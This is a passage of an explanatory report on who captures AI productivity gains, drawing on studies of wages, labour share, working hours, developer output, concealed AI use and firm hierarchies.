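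These are only plans, and they could change if a clerk threatens to leave. But Brüll and colleagues cite an actual case in Germany, where an unexpected 10% rise in the fixed fees of architects and engineers increased employers' personal net income by 8%, and their employees' wages did not go up.

### A larger gain in American industries

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, find much bigger effects in the United States. They estimated how exposed each industry in each state was to AI from the mix of occupations it employed there before the pandemic. Oil companies in Texas, for example, had a different proportion of programmers from those in Oklahoma. Johnston and Makridis then tracked output and employment in records covering more than 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024.

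Makridis and Johnston express the effect per standard deviation of exposure, roughly the step from an average industry to one more exposed than five-sixths of the others. According to the paper's abstract, that step raises output by 7%. In an article on the same research for ProMarket, an online publication at the University of Chicago, they put the figure at roughly 10% by 2024, with employment up 3.9% and the total wage bill up 4.8%. They calculate that workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Labour started with about 60% of output, so a 4.8% rise in the wage bill adds 2.88 for every 100 of initial output, or about 29% of the 10 added in total.

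The table repeats their calculation and separates pay for added workers from raises. The second column uses the abstract's 7% for output and assumes the wage and employment figures stay the same.

| Per $100 of original output | Output up 10% | Output up 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for added workers, at the old rate | $2.34 | $2.34 |
| Higher pay per worker | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| Left for owners and new equipment | $7.12 | $4.12 |
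| Workers' part of the extra output | 29% | 41% |
| Labour share afterwards, from 60% | 57.2% | 58.8% |

Most of the workers' part went to people in new jobs, who also put in the hours. Raises came to only 5 to 8 cents of each extra dollar, so the 29 cents doesn't mean that someone whose output rises by a dollar earns 29 cents more. It matches what Kline and colleagues found for patents, but the two figures aren't comparable because theirs measures the rise in average pay for each extra dollar of surplus per worker.

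Makridis and Johnston write that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure lowers the labour share by five percentage points. Their figures imply a fall of about three points, from 60% to 57%. They may have meant 5%, which is roughly how much the share shrinks relative to its starting level. They also describe the gains that don't go to workers as profit, although some of that money has to pay for any extra computers and other equipment.

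The effects begin in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, which is a reason to doubt that AI caused them. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which writes code, and Jasper, which writes marketing copy. But a 7% to 10% rise in output is a lot to attribute to such new tools. 2021 was also the year of the recovery from the pandemic, when office work had moved online and demand for software was booming. The study's method removes the effect of any boom across a whole state or industry, but not of one that favoured, say, the Texas oil firms with more programmers.

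The split varied by type of work. Where AI needs a person to work with it, employment rose by about 4% and pay also rose. Where AI can do tasks alone, employment didn't change significantly and total wages fell slightly. This is what we would expect if AI makes some people's work more valuable and others easier to replace. In separate data on individuals, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure raised hourly wages by 1.0% to 1.1% by 2023–24. The effect was 1.4% for college graduates and 0.46% for other workers. Wages began to rise in 2022, a year after output did, so owners may have gained more at first partly because pay takes time to renegotiate.

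Workers also did better where they changed jobs more often. Exposed industries added jobs in states that had high labour turnover before AI, but practically none in states with low turnover, where wage gains were also smaller. Makridis and Johnston found much larger wage effects when they counted people who had moved to a different occupation. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from moving to better-paid work, as it did for the Danes who changed occupation.

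The Danish study found no gains for most workers, probably mainly because it measures something different from the American one. It compares people who use chatbots with colleagues who don't. The American study compares whole industries, including new firms and the people they hire, and measures how far AI could help with the work instead of who actually uses it. The American study can therefore pick up gains that spread beyond users, but also changes that have nothing to do with AI. Makridis and Johnston also point out that collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers and only about 12% of Americans, so Danish pay may adjust more slowly. That can't be the whole explanation, because Humlum and Vestergaard report that most workers in their eleven occupations negotiate their pay every year.

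### A model in which poorer workers gain more

Studies of exposed occupations provide little evidence about cleaners, drivers or mechanics, who may gain when other people's work gets cheaper. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises a model of the whole economy by the economists Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, published in January 2026. They took the productivity gains that management consultants made with AI in an experiment and scaled them to other occupations according to how much language models could help with each. The model then calculates how pay changes as firms replace some workers, lower costs increase demand, and people change jobs.

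Average real income rises by 8.7% in the model, and by about 9.3% for people who didn't finish high school. Real wages rise in every occupation, but least for scientific technicians and administrative staff, whose work AI can do more easily. Scientific technicians' share of employment falls by about 2.5%, while that of mechanics and transport workers rises by almost 1.5%. This movement spreads the gains, because technicians become scarcer and the occupations they join have more competition for jobs. If people found it harder to switch occupations, wage gains would differ more between them.

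These figures are predictions, and the difference between 8.7% and 9.3% is small. Carpena and Galle say some of their steps rest on strong assumptions. The model covers replacement, demand and movement between jobs, but as RFBerlin describes it, it leaves out employers who keep the gain as profit because rivals can't undercut them. German tax advisers expect to be in that position. The model is therefore better evidence about which workers might gain from competition than about how much competition there will be.

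### The record-low American labour share

Workers' share of income in the United States is at its lowest on record by two official measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Commerce Department divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy, including government. By that measure the share was 49.6% in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. The two figures are not directly comparable because they have different denominators.

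A low labour share doesn't show that AI caused it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains behind the record low largely came before the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and firms holding back on hiring after the pandemic. The official figures are broadly consistent with this. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. It grew much faster in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.9% with no increase in hours, but that can't explain a labour share that had already reached a record low in the second quarter.

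Price changes complicate the comparison of pay and productivity, as they did for Britain in the industrial revolution. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay by 0.7% after adjusting for consumer prices. Before that adjustment, pay rose by about 4.2%, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 1.8%. The labour share fell anyway, which means the prices firms received rose by more than 1.8%. Roytburg mentions that oil drove inflation up in the spring and summer. When an oil producer sells the same amount of oil at a higher price and pays the same wages, the labour share falls without any new technology.

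Johnston and Makridis nevertheless believe that AI has already lowered the labour share in exposed industries. Both they and Daco can be right, because a comparison between industries doesn't measure how much of the national decline is due to AI. Daco also expects the gains to go first to a few large firms, as in earlier technological booms. In the 1990s, cheaper software then spread through the economy and wage growth followed, but he sees no guarantee that this will happen again, and he thinks the labour share could fall below 50%.

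A falling labour share needn't mean falling wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that in a competitive economy there is a labour share at which wages are highest, and that it depends only on how much capital there is per worker. Above that level, more automation raises pay even as it lowers labour's share. An invented example based on a standard textbook formula shows how:

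pay = s × k^(1 − s)

Here s is the labour share, which automation lowers, and k is capital per worker. With k at 10, a labour share of 60% gives pay of 1.51. If automation lowers the share to 50%, output per worker rises by 26% and pay rises to 1.58. Workers are about 5% better off, though they get only about 11% of the extra output. Pay peaks at a labour share of about 43% and falls to 1.50 at a share of 30%, slightly lower than at the start.

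Autor and Kausik assume that firms compete for workers and customers. If the labour share is falling because firms face little competition, owners may get all of the gains. Pay after inflation is therefore a better guide than the labour share to whether workers are better off. It is currently rising in the United States, but much more slowly than output per hour.

### Deciding how much to give back

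Where no contract sets the split, senior managers often decide it. *The AI productivity boom has bosses asking what's in it for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) describes how executives discussed the question at a conference in October. According to the chief revenue officer of the job-search company Indeed, AI saves its employees six hours a week, and the company wants them to use the time for creative work. Amanda Poole, who runs human resources at the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, asked how a 20% productivity gain should be divided and what part the company would "give back". The company has begun to explore a "well-being quotient" for this, but she said it hadn't solved the problem.

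With a 20% productivity gain, people could do 40 hours of work in 33 hours and 20 minutes. If the company gave back half of the saved time, everyone could finish 3 hours and 20 minutes early each week. Poole's wording assumes that the company receives the whole gain first and then decides what to return. An employee with a better offer elsewhere could instead ask what the company will pay to keep them.

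IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes to strengthen workers' position by law. The British think tank wants employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult staff, or even negotiate with them, before introducing it. It also wants new bargaining rights for unions and seats for workers on company boards. In the pay formula, these measures would mainly increase the worker's share of the surplus. They could also affect who decides how a firm uses AI, which the formula leaves out.

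Makridis and Johnston instead want governments to remove barriers to changing jobs, such as licensing rules and benefits that people lose when they move, so that workers can go where AI has made their labour more valuable. That would mainly improve workers' outside option. Their evidence on high-turnover states supports the idea, and so does the experience of the Danes who changed occupation, with the same uncertainty about cause. Removing these barriers would do less for people who can't move, or whose skills AI makes less valuable everywhere.

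The two approaches overlap in IPPR's proposal for portable benefits. A levy would pay into a fund for each worker, who could spend it on union membership, training or legal help and keep it when changing jobs. This could matter most in small firms. Half of the German tax practices have nine employees or fewer, and a clerk in an office that small is unlikely to have a union negotiator on site.

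## Does AI lighten work or intensify it?

Payroll records measure paid hours but not how demanding they are, so Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley watched people at work. From April to December 2025 they studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. They visited two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, and held more than 40 interviews with engineers, designers and other staff. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. Even so, employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. Ranganathan and Ye reported this in the Harvard Business Review in February 2026, and beSpacific's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026) reproduces the opening of their article.

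### How quicker tasks made fuller days

Ye told Laura Counts in an interview that this happened as people took on work they would once have left to a colleague, or that nobody would have attempted, and so came to see their own jobs as broader. That sometimes made work for others. Scientific American describes engineers who ended up helping colleagues finish software the colleagues had produced by prompting an AI.

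Work also spread into breaks. Sending a prompt takes only a few seconds, so people did it at lunch, before meetings or in the evening when an idea came to them, and the day lost some of its natural stopping points. Many also kept several tasks going at once, for example by running an AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Workers revived tasks they had long put off, partly because the AI felt like a "partner", according to a passage from the article that the programmer Willison quotes. He recognised the effect from his own work and called it exhausting.

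Ye was most surprised by the difference between how people felt in the moment and how they felt later. While they were prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and being able to do more. Looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. The machinists in Burawoy's study also pushed themselves partly for the satisfaction of it. Ye thinks a vicious cycle can follow, in which extra output becomes expected and people have to do still more to stand out. Taylor's workers went slow to avoid such a cycle.

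Unrecorded work can make a productivity gain look larger than it is. Suppose the ten claims handlers, who now process 1,250 claims a week instead of 1,000, each also work four unrecorded hours a week at lunch and in the evening. The firm records 1,250 claims from 400 paid hours, a 25% rise in output per hour. Over all 440 hours, the rise is under 14%. At the team's usual rate, the other 40 hours would have cost the owners $1,000.

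Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the change AI caused. A technology company in 2025 might have demanded more of its staff anyway, and people who are eager to use AI may also be eager to take on extra work. The staff already had AI when the study began, so any comparison with earlier years relied on their memories. The study also covered only one company, in an industry where AI is unusually useful. It is good evidence of how intensification can happen, but it doesn't show how common intensification is or how many hours it adds. By contrast, when *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, many answered that they did the same work faster.

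Ye suggests that companies adopt an "AI practice" in which teams pause before major decisions, deal with AI output in batches instead of as it arrives, and protect time for talking to each other. This might make the day less fragmented, but it would not stop a manager from raising targets.

### Longer days in the time diaries

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) measures working hours across the United States using the American Time Use Survey, which each year asks several thousand people to account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. The paper uses diaries from about 124,000 people between 2004 and 2023. It excludes the technology industry to focus on workers who use AI rather than build it.

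Their main test compares 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. They ranked occupations by how much a tool like ChatGPT could help with the tasks in them, then compared how working time changed across that ranking. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. The extra work is more than 10% of the survey average of 35.2 hours, and it appeared only in occupations where people had been working less than 45 hours.

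Over the whole period from 2004 to 2023, the same increase in exposure, measured with AI patents, was associated with 2.25 more hours, or about 1.15 when comparing each occupation only with itself over time. The lost leisure was mostly time spent socialising, relaxing or travelling, while screen time hardly changed.

Jiang and colleagues give three reasons why AI might lengthen the workday, drawn from a standard model of an employer who can't fully observe effort. If AI makes an hour of work more valuable, longer hours become more worthwhile. If AI makes effort easier to observe, the employer can reward it more precisely, so people put in more effort. And if workers don't receive much of the gain, they don't become well off enough to choose more free time.

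They tested the second reason, monitoring, using the sudden move to remote work in 2020, when many employers bought software to watch staff at home. Among 65 occupations that people could do remotely, those at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI surveillance saw hours rise afterwards by about 2.2 a week more than those at the 25th. Software that directs or evaluates work had this effect, while software for rewarding and disciplining people had no clear effect. Hours showed no such link among self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them. That makes it less likely that the pandemic changed these occupations in some other way, although only a tenth of respondents were self-employed and the pandemic may have affected their work differently. Complaints about surveillance on the job review site Glassdoor were also about 9% more common for the same increase in AI exposure.

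The test of bargaining power was whether hours grew less where workers had better alternatives. In occupations where AI mainly assists people, the usual step in exposure was associated with 2.8 more hours a week. The increase was 0.75 hours smaller where jobs were spread over many employers, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. It was 2.9 hours smaller, and so almost zero, where employers had the most vacancies relative to staff. This fits the pay formula, in which a better outside option raises what a worker gets, except that these workers seem to have taken their share as time. Hours also grew less where the employer had few competitors, though the difference was clear on only one of two measures. Firms with few competitors can keep their prices up, which leaves them more to share with their staff.

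Hourly wages were also higher in the occupations that AI assists, so some of the extra work was probably paid. But for salaried workers, Jiang and colleagues had to calculate hourly wages by dividing weekly earnings by the hours people said they usually worked. Someone who earns $1,000 a week, reports 40 hours and actually works 44 appears to earn $25 an hour but really earns $22.73.

### Why Danish payrolls show nothing

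There are good reasons to doubt that ChatGPT caused the whole 3.75 hours. The ranking is based on what ChatGPT could do in an occupation, so it includes people who never used it. If half the people in the more exposed occupations had started using it by 2023, and nobody in the less exposed ones had, each user would have had to work 7.5 hours longer every week for use alone to explain the result. Managers might have raised their expectations of everyone, but that seems early for a tool only a few months old. The occupations where ChatGPT can help are also mostly ones people can do from home, so changes in remote work in 2023 could have produced some of the result. The diaries also end before employers had AI agents that work on their own for long stretches, so they provide little evidence about the tools that Ranganathan and Ye saw.

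Danish records studied by Humlum and Vestergaard show no change in hours by the end of 2024 and rule out an average effect above 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. The disagreement probably isn't due to hours rising for users and non-users alike, because the eleven occupations' share of all Danish hours stayed steady.

A better explanation may be that the two studies measure different things. Payroll data record the hours an employer reports, while a diary records what people say they did, including the prompt they sent at nine in the evening. The economist Joshua Gans uses a model in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* to show why unpaid work can go unnoticed. People sometimes enjoy a productive task and give it more time than the employer pays for, so two jobs that look identical on the payroll can involve different amounts of work. Payroll data from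 the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, where AI made extra work feel rewarding, might have shown no change.

This can't be the whole explanation, however. Jiang and colleagues also found that, over the longer period from 2004 to 2023, hourly workers worked more where exposure was higher, and their extra time should normally appear on the payroll. Denmark also has stronger unions than the United States, so if bargaining power limits longer days, the effect should be smaller there. Linking diaries and payroll records for the same people would show how much unpaid work AI adds, but nobody has done this yet. For now, the diaries are reasonable evidence that Americans in exposed occupations worked longer in 2023, but weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

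### An order to double output

Software companies can measure work in more detail, because their systems record every change a developer makes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally check before merging it into the product. The company gave the researchers its records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

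The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active in both periods went from 22.9 to 49.3, so new staff don't explain the rise. Output changed little when the order came, but it rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing as the developer used it more. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Part of the increase in early 2026 occurred among users and non-users alike, so He and colleagues can say only that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. They consider this an upper bound for the industry, since the company put no limit on AI spending and had plenty of new code, where the tools help most.

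Most of the increase did not come from working longer. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, which accounts for at most a fifth of the increase. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Developers also did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. These records are better evidence of a real gain than the diaries, but they only show when somebody did something. A developer who ran four AI agents through the afternoon would look the same as one who had an easy day, if both produced the same code.

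The extra code also gave each reviewer about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company dealt with this mostly by checking less by hand. The share of pull requests checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% before the order to 84% by the end, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. Only 21% got a written comment from a person, down from 39%. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, so quality didn't collapse, but that figure would miss defects that surface months later. If there are any, part of the gain came at the expense of whoever has to fix them.

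AI spending per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, from $42 a month to $856. That is still small beside a programmer's salary.

### What happens to the extra code

The larger question is whether more code means more software that somebody wants. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on a task. The table shows output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without AI.

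| Stage of the work | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A developer with these tools thus saves 180% more sets of changes but releases only 30% more finished versions. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't release software, as Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes, testing and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so neither easily replaces the other.

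A simplified version of their model shows what that number implies. Suppose a release needs code and human checking in equal measure, and let both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × checking⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI produces 2.8 times as much code and the amount of checking stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited code would raise output by 26%. If the people who check the code also work 10% harder, that adds 9.5% to output when they have 2.8 times as much code to check, compared with 4.5% before AI.

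This may be one reason AI could intensify work in some jobs even as it does much of the work in others. An extra hour from a reviewer now brings the employer more than twice as much as before, so the employer has more to gain from pushing reviewers to work faster. By the pay formula, reviewers should also be able to ask for higher pay because they are worth more to the firm, unless the firm can replace them or lets an automated reviewer take over, as the company that ordered its developers to double output did.

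Much of the extra effort may produce no gain for anyone to capture. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, though by very different amounts. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four, and more new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Time spent on an app nobody opens doesn't lead to profit, pay or lower prices, though the AI company still gets its fee. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or whether good ones take time to find users. Their figures also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where improvements could save money.

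### Keeping the saved time

A worker who finishes early can also say nothing. If a claims handler does 40 hours' work in 32 and doesn't mention it, the firm's output and wage bill stay the same and the handler gets the whole gain as an easier week. This resembles soldiering, the deliberate slow working that Frederick Taylor described, except that the worker is hiding a faster way of doing the job.

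Many people do hide their use of AI, but surveys give very different figures because they ask different questions. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,037 American workers for the software company WalkMe, in which 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. *Why your employees are lying about using AI* (Redelinghuys, 2026) gives the accounting firm KPMG's worldwide figure of 57% for people who hide their use and present the output as their own. In a British survey, 81% of weekly users did not always disclose their use, including those who usually did, according to HRreview's *Most workers ‘hide their AI use as training gap widens’*. The WalkMe figures are the most useful because the survey asked workers the same question two years in a row, and they suggest that concealment is becoming less common. All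 of these surveys come from companies that sell software or advice to employers.

Some workers hide their AI use for reasons other than protecting free time. eMarketer's *AI at work* describes a survey of office workers in six countries in which 32% kept their AI use from their employers. Of those, 36% said they liked having a "secret advantage", which could mean shorter days or a better chance of promotion. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reports research by the consulting firm Deloitte in which many workers hid their AI use because they worried managers would decide AI could do their jobs. Such fear can lead people to do more work. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, reports that among American employees already anxious about layoffs, 60.7% had used AI to take over a colleague's tasks and 62.8% had never told their manager that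 AI was doing the work. Some older workers see no need to mention their AI use, according to BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*.

So the number of people who hide their AI use is a poor guide to how much saved time they keep. In the Danish survey, fewer than 10% of chatbot users admitted to taking extra breaks or leisure. The true figure would have to be several times higher for free time to be the main use of the gain.

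### What it costs to admit to using AI

People who fear that colleagues will think less of them for using AI are often right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports a series of experiments on this. Participants expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source, a finding also described in an earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024). Other participants did judge employees who used AI that way. In a hiring task where choices affected participants' own earnings, those who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

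The same thing happens with identical work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The lower rating is partly reasonable, because good code is weaker evidence of a person's skill if an AI helped to write it, but that doesn't explain why the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

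*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found that people also pay workers less if they have used AI. The result was consistent across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, whatever the type of task and however good participants thought the work was. Some of the studies involved real payments to gig workers. Participants thought that people who used AI had put in less effort, and seemed to be paying partly for effort.

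Suppose a freelancer charges $100 for a report that takes four hours, or $25 an hour, and AI cuts the time for the same report to two hours. If the client doesn't know, the freelancer earns $50 an hour. If the client finds out and pays $70, the freelancer earns $35 an hour and the client captures $30 of the gain. If the client pays only $50, the freelancer is back to $25 an hour and the client captures the whole gain.

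People other than employers also hold these attitudes. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on AI less when they expected a human resources manager to see how much they had used it. Some of the same workers later rated other people's profiles, with a bonus for predicting who would do best. They marked down heavy users of AI, although they had just been judged the same way themselves. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had completed a task with a language model.

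In most of these experiments, people judge strangers on a few facts, while a manager who has worked with someone for years knows much more about them. The Danish records also show no sign that employers paid chatbot users less. The penalty probably matters most where the buyer knows little about the worker, as in freelance work and hiring, and it may shrink as AI becomes ordinary. For now, workers have reason to hide their AI use even when they don't intend to keep the saved time for themselves. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which the software company had people judge a colleague's email summary, with or without a note saying that AI had helped, and found that the note did not benefit the colleague.

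Workers can keep quiet most easily if they use a private subscription. The company that wanted twice the output could see from its logs which developers used its AI tools each month and how heavily. An employee who uses the employer's tools leaves the same kind of record, and a manager who reads it can see who has time to spare. This gives workers a reason to pay for AI themselves, as some of those in Woollacott's article do, even when the company offers a free licence.

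## Do executives, middle managers, owners or AI suppliers gain most?

Executives can see how much each manager's team uses AI from the same logs that managers can use to check on their staff. To test the claim that gains from AI flow to management, we have to look at executives, middle managers, owners and AI suppliers separately. It also helps to separate income from the right to make decisions, because a person can gain one and lose the other.

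### A firm as a hierarchy of knowledge

In 2000, Luis Garicano set out what is now a standard economic explanation of why firms have managers. Workers solve the problems they can and pass harder ones up to someone who knows more and spends the day on them. In this model, managers mainly make scarce knowledge go further, since one expert's answers can serve many workers.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this model. They describe each person's knowledge by a number z between 0 and 1, the share of problems that the person can solve alone. Answering a question costs the expert a fraction h of the time a worker spends on one task. The number of workers an expert can help is therefore

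team size = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

If answering a question takes a tenth as long as doing a task, and workers solve 80% of problems alone, one expert can help 50 workers. If the expert can solve 95% of problems, this help lets the team complete 7.5 more of every 50 tasks. Working alone, the expert would complete fewer than one task in the same time.

### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

Ide and Talamàs treat AI as a technology that turns computing power into any number of agents with the same knowledge. Autonomous AI can do tasks and answer questions, while non-autonomous AI can only answer questions. A basic AI knows about as much as someone who would be a worker if AI didn't exist, and an advanced AI about as much as someone who would be an expert.

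The table shows pay in an example from the paper, where knowledge is spread evenly across the population and a question takes half as long as a task. The basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and the advanced AI 85%. The pay figures come from the model's equations and are measured in units where 1 is the output of someone who solves every problem alone.

| Type of AI | Least knowledgeable person | Person who knows as much as the AI | Most knowledgeable person |
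|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 1.58 |
| Basic, works alone | 0.27 | 0.43 (was 0.58) | 2.00 |
| Basic, only assists | 0.43 | 0.59 (was 0.58) | 1.56 |
| Advanced, works alone | 0.43 | 0.85 (was 1.00) | 2.00 |
| Advanced, only assists | 0.85 | 0.91 (was 1.00) | 1.24 |

AI that works alone is best for the most knowledgeable people, because they can supervise many cheap AI workers. A better AI needs help less often, so each expert can supervise more copies, but each copy also benefits less from the help. In this example the two effects cancel out, so the top expert earns 2.00 either way.

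The least knowledgeable people do badly when a basic AI works alone, because the best experts switch to supervising AI and leave them with less capable help. An advanced AI raises their pay, since they can ask it for help. They gain most when AI can only assist, because it doesn't compete with them for tasks. Its computing power also costs next to nothing, since it can't earn anything by working alone. A rule that limited AI to assisting would make pay more equal, but total output would be lower than with autonomous AI.

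The middle column is closest to the position of many middle managers. Before an advanced AI arrives, someone who can solve 85% of problems works as one of the less knowledgeable experts, answering questions from the weakest workers. An AI that can solve as many can do this job, so the manager's pay falls.

In the December 2024 version of Ide and Talamàs' paper, basic and advanced AI also have opposite effects on firms. Basic autonomous AI makes firms smaller and less decentralised. The best workers become experts, and the remaining workers need more help, so each expert can help fewer of them. Advanced autonomous AI pushes some experts back into ordinary work, where they rarely need help, so firms become larger and leave more of the problem-solving to workers.

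Ide and Talamàs think the distinction between AI that assists workers and AI that acts as a worker explains why studies of AI disagree. Experiments in which AI assisted people often found the largest gains among weaker workers. But after ChatGPT's release, job ads fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives, as one would expect if employers saw AI as a basic worker.

The model can't show whether owners gain, because competition removes all profit. In this model, the top expert's advantage ends once AI can solve every problem that people can. If there is more computing power than work to do, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), a follow-up by the same economists, people and AI each know things that the other doesn't, so they can no longer be ranked on one scale.

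AI also makes mistakes that look like correct answers. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models firms in which someone has to check AI's work, and the number of workers per expert first shrinks and then grows as AI improves. Firms may therefore need at least as many senior people as before for some time. The paper cites research in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% to 10% within six quarters and kept about the same number of senior staff. Humlum and Vestergaard found little sign of such a fall in junior employment in Denmark.

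### From the café to headquarters

In these models, answers pass down to the people who ask. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines what happens when knowledge moves up instead. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well because much of what matters is known only to the person on the spot. AI weakens this argument because it can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can use, and can process far more of that data than any human planner.

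Their example is a chain of cafés. Local managers and headquarters both put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat, and then divide what they produce. A manager who owns the ovens could carry on alone if the two sides fell out, and so gets a larger share and has more reason to make the effort. If only the manager has the local knowledge, headquarters can't use the ovens without the manager, so it is more efficient for the manager to own them.

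Once headquarters can obtain the knowledge, coordination counts for more. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

coordination gain > (N ÷ K) × (1 + a × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. The coordination gain is how many times as valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters runs the cafés together, and a is the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could obtain alone. With 100 cafés and a = 0.2, coordination has to make extra effort 4.8 times as valuable if headquarters can keep track of 25 cafés, but only 1.2 times as valuable if AI lets it keep track of all 100.

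Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their clearest evidence on managers is from the 1980s, when the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields ran its shops with software that dictated when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock.

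They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. These trends fit the prediction, but they began long before modern AI, and a large chain can still let its store managers decide what to sell. Anthropic's experiment with an AI running a small shop, which they also mention, did not make a profit.

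Farach's *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites research by Bloom and colleagues showing that older information technology moved decisions down the hierarchy, while communication technology moved them up. AI does some of both. Easier coordination might also help firms buy from one another instead of doing everything themselves. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that this will break up companies in fast-moving industries, even though better monitoring would also let hierarchical firms grow.

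Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions that favour local decisions:

- Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a customer's face gives away, and AI has little data on rare situations.
- A distant controller may react too slowly, for example in combat or high-speed trading.
- In turbulent times, a quick response to local news can be worth more than coordination.
- Privacy law, professional licences or public opinion may require a person to decide.
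- Headquarters' own knowledge may become easy to pass on to local managers.

The last condition may already apply to many office workers. A café manager with a good chatbot can get analysis that once required a department at head office. This may give the manager more freedom, depending partly on whether head office lets staff act on the answers.

### Fewer layers and harder-pressed middle managers

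In a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, around 41% of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*). Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey are among the companies cutting layers (Nolan, 2025, *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*). Companies also cut managers for reasons unrelated to AI, so neither report shows how many management jobs were lost because of it.

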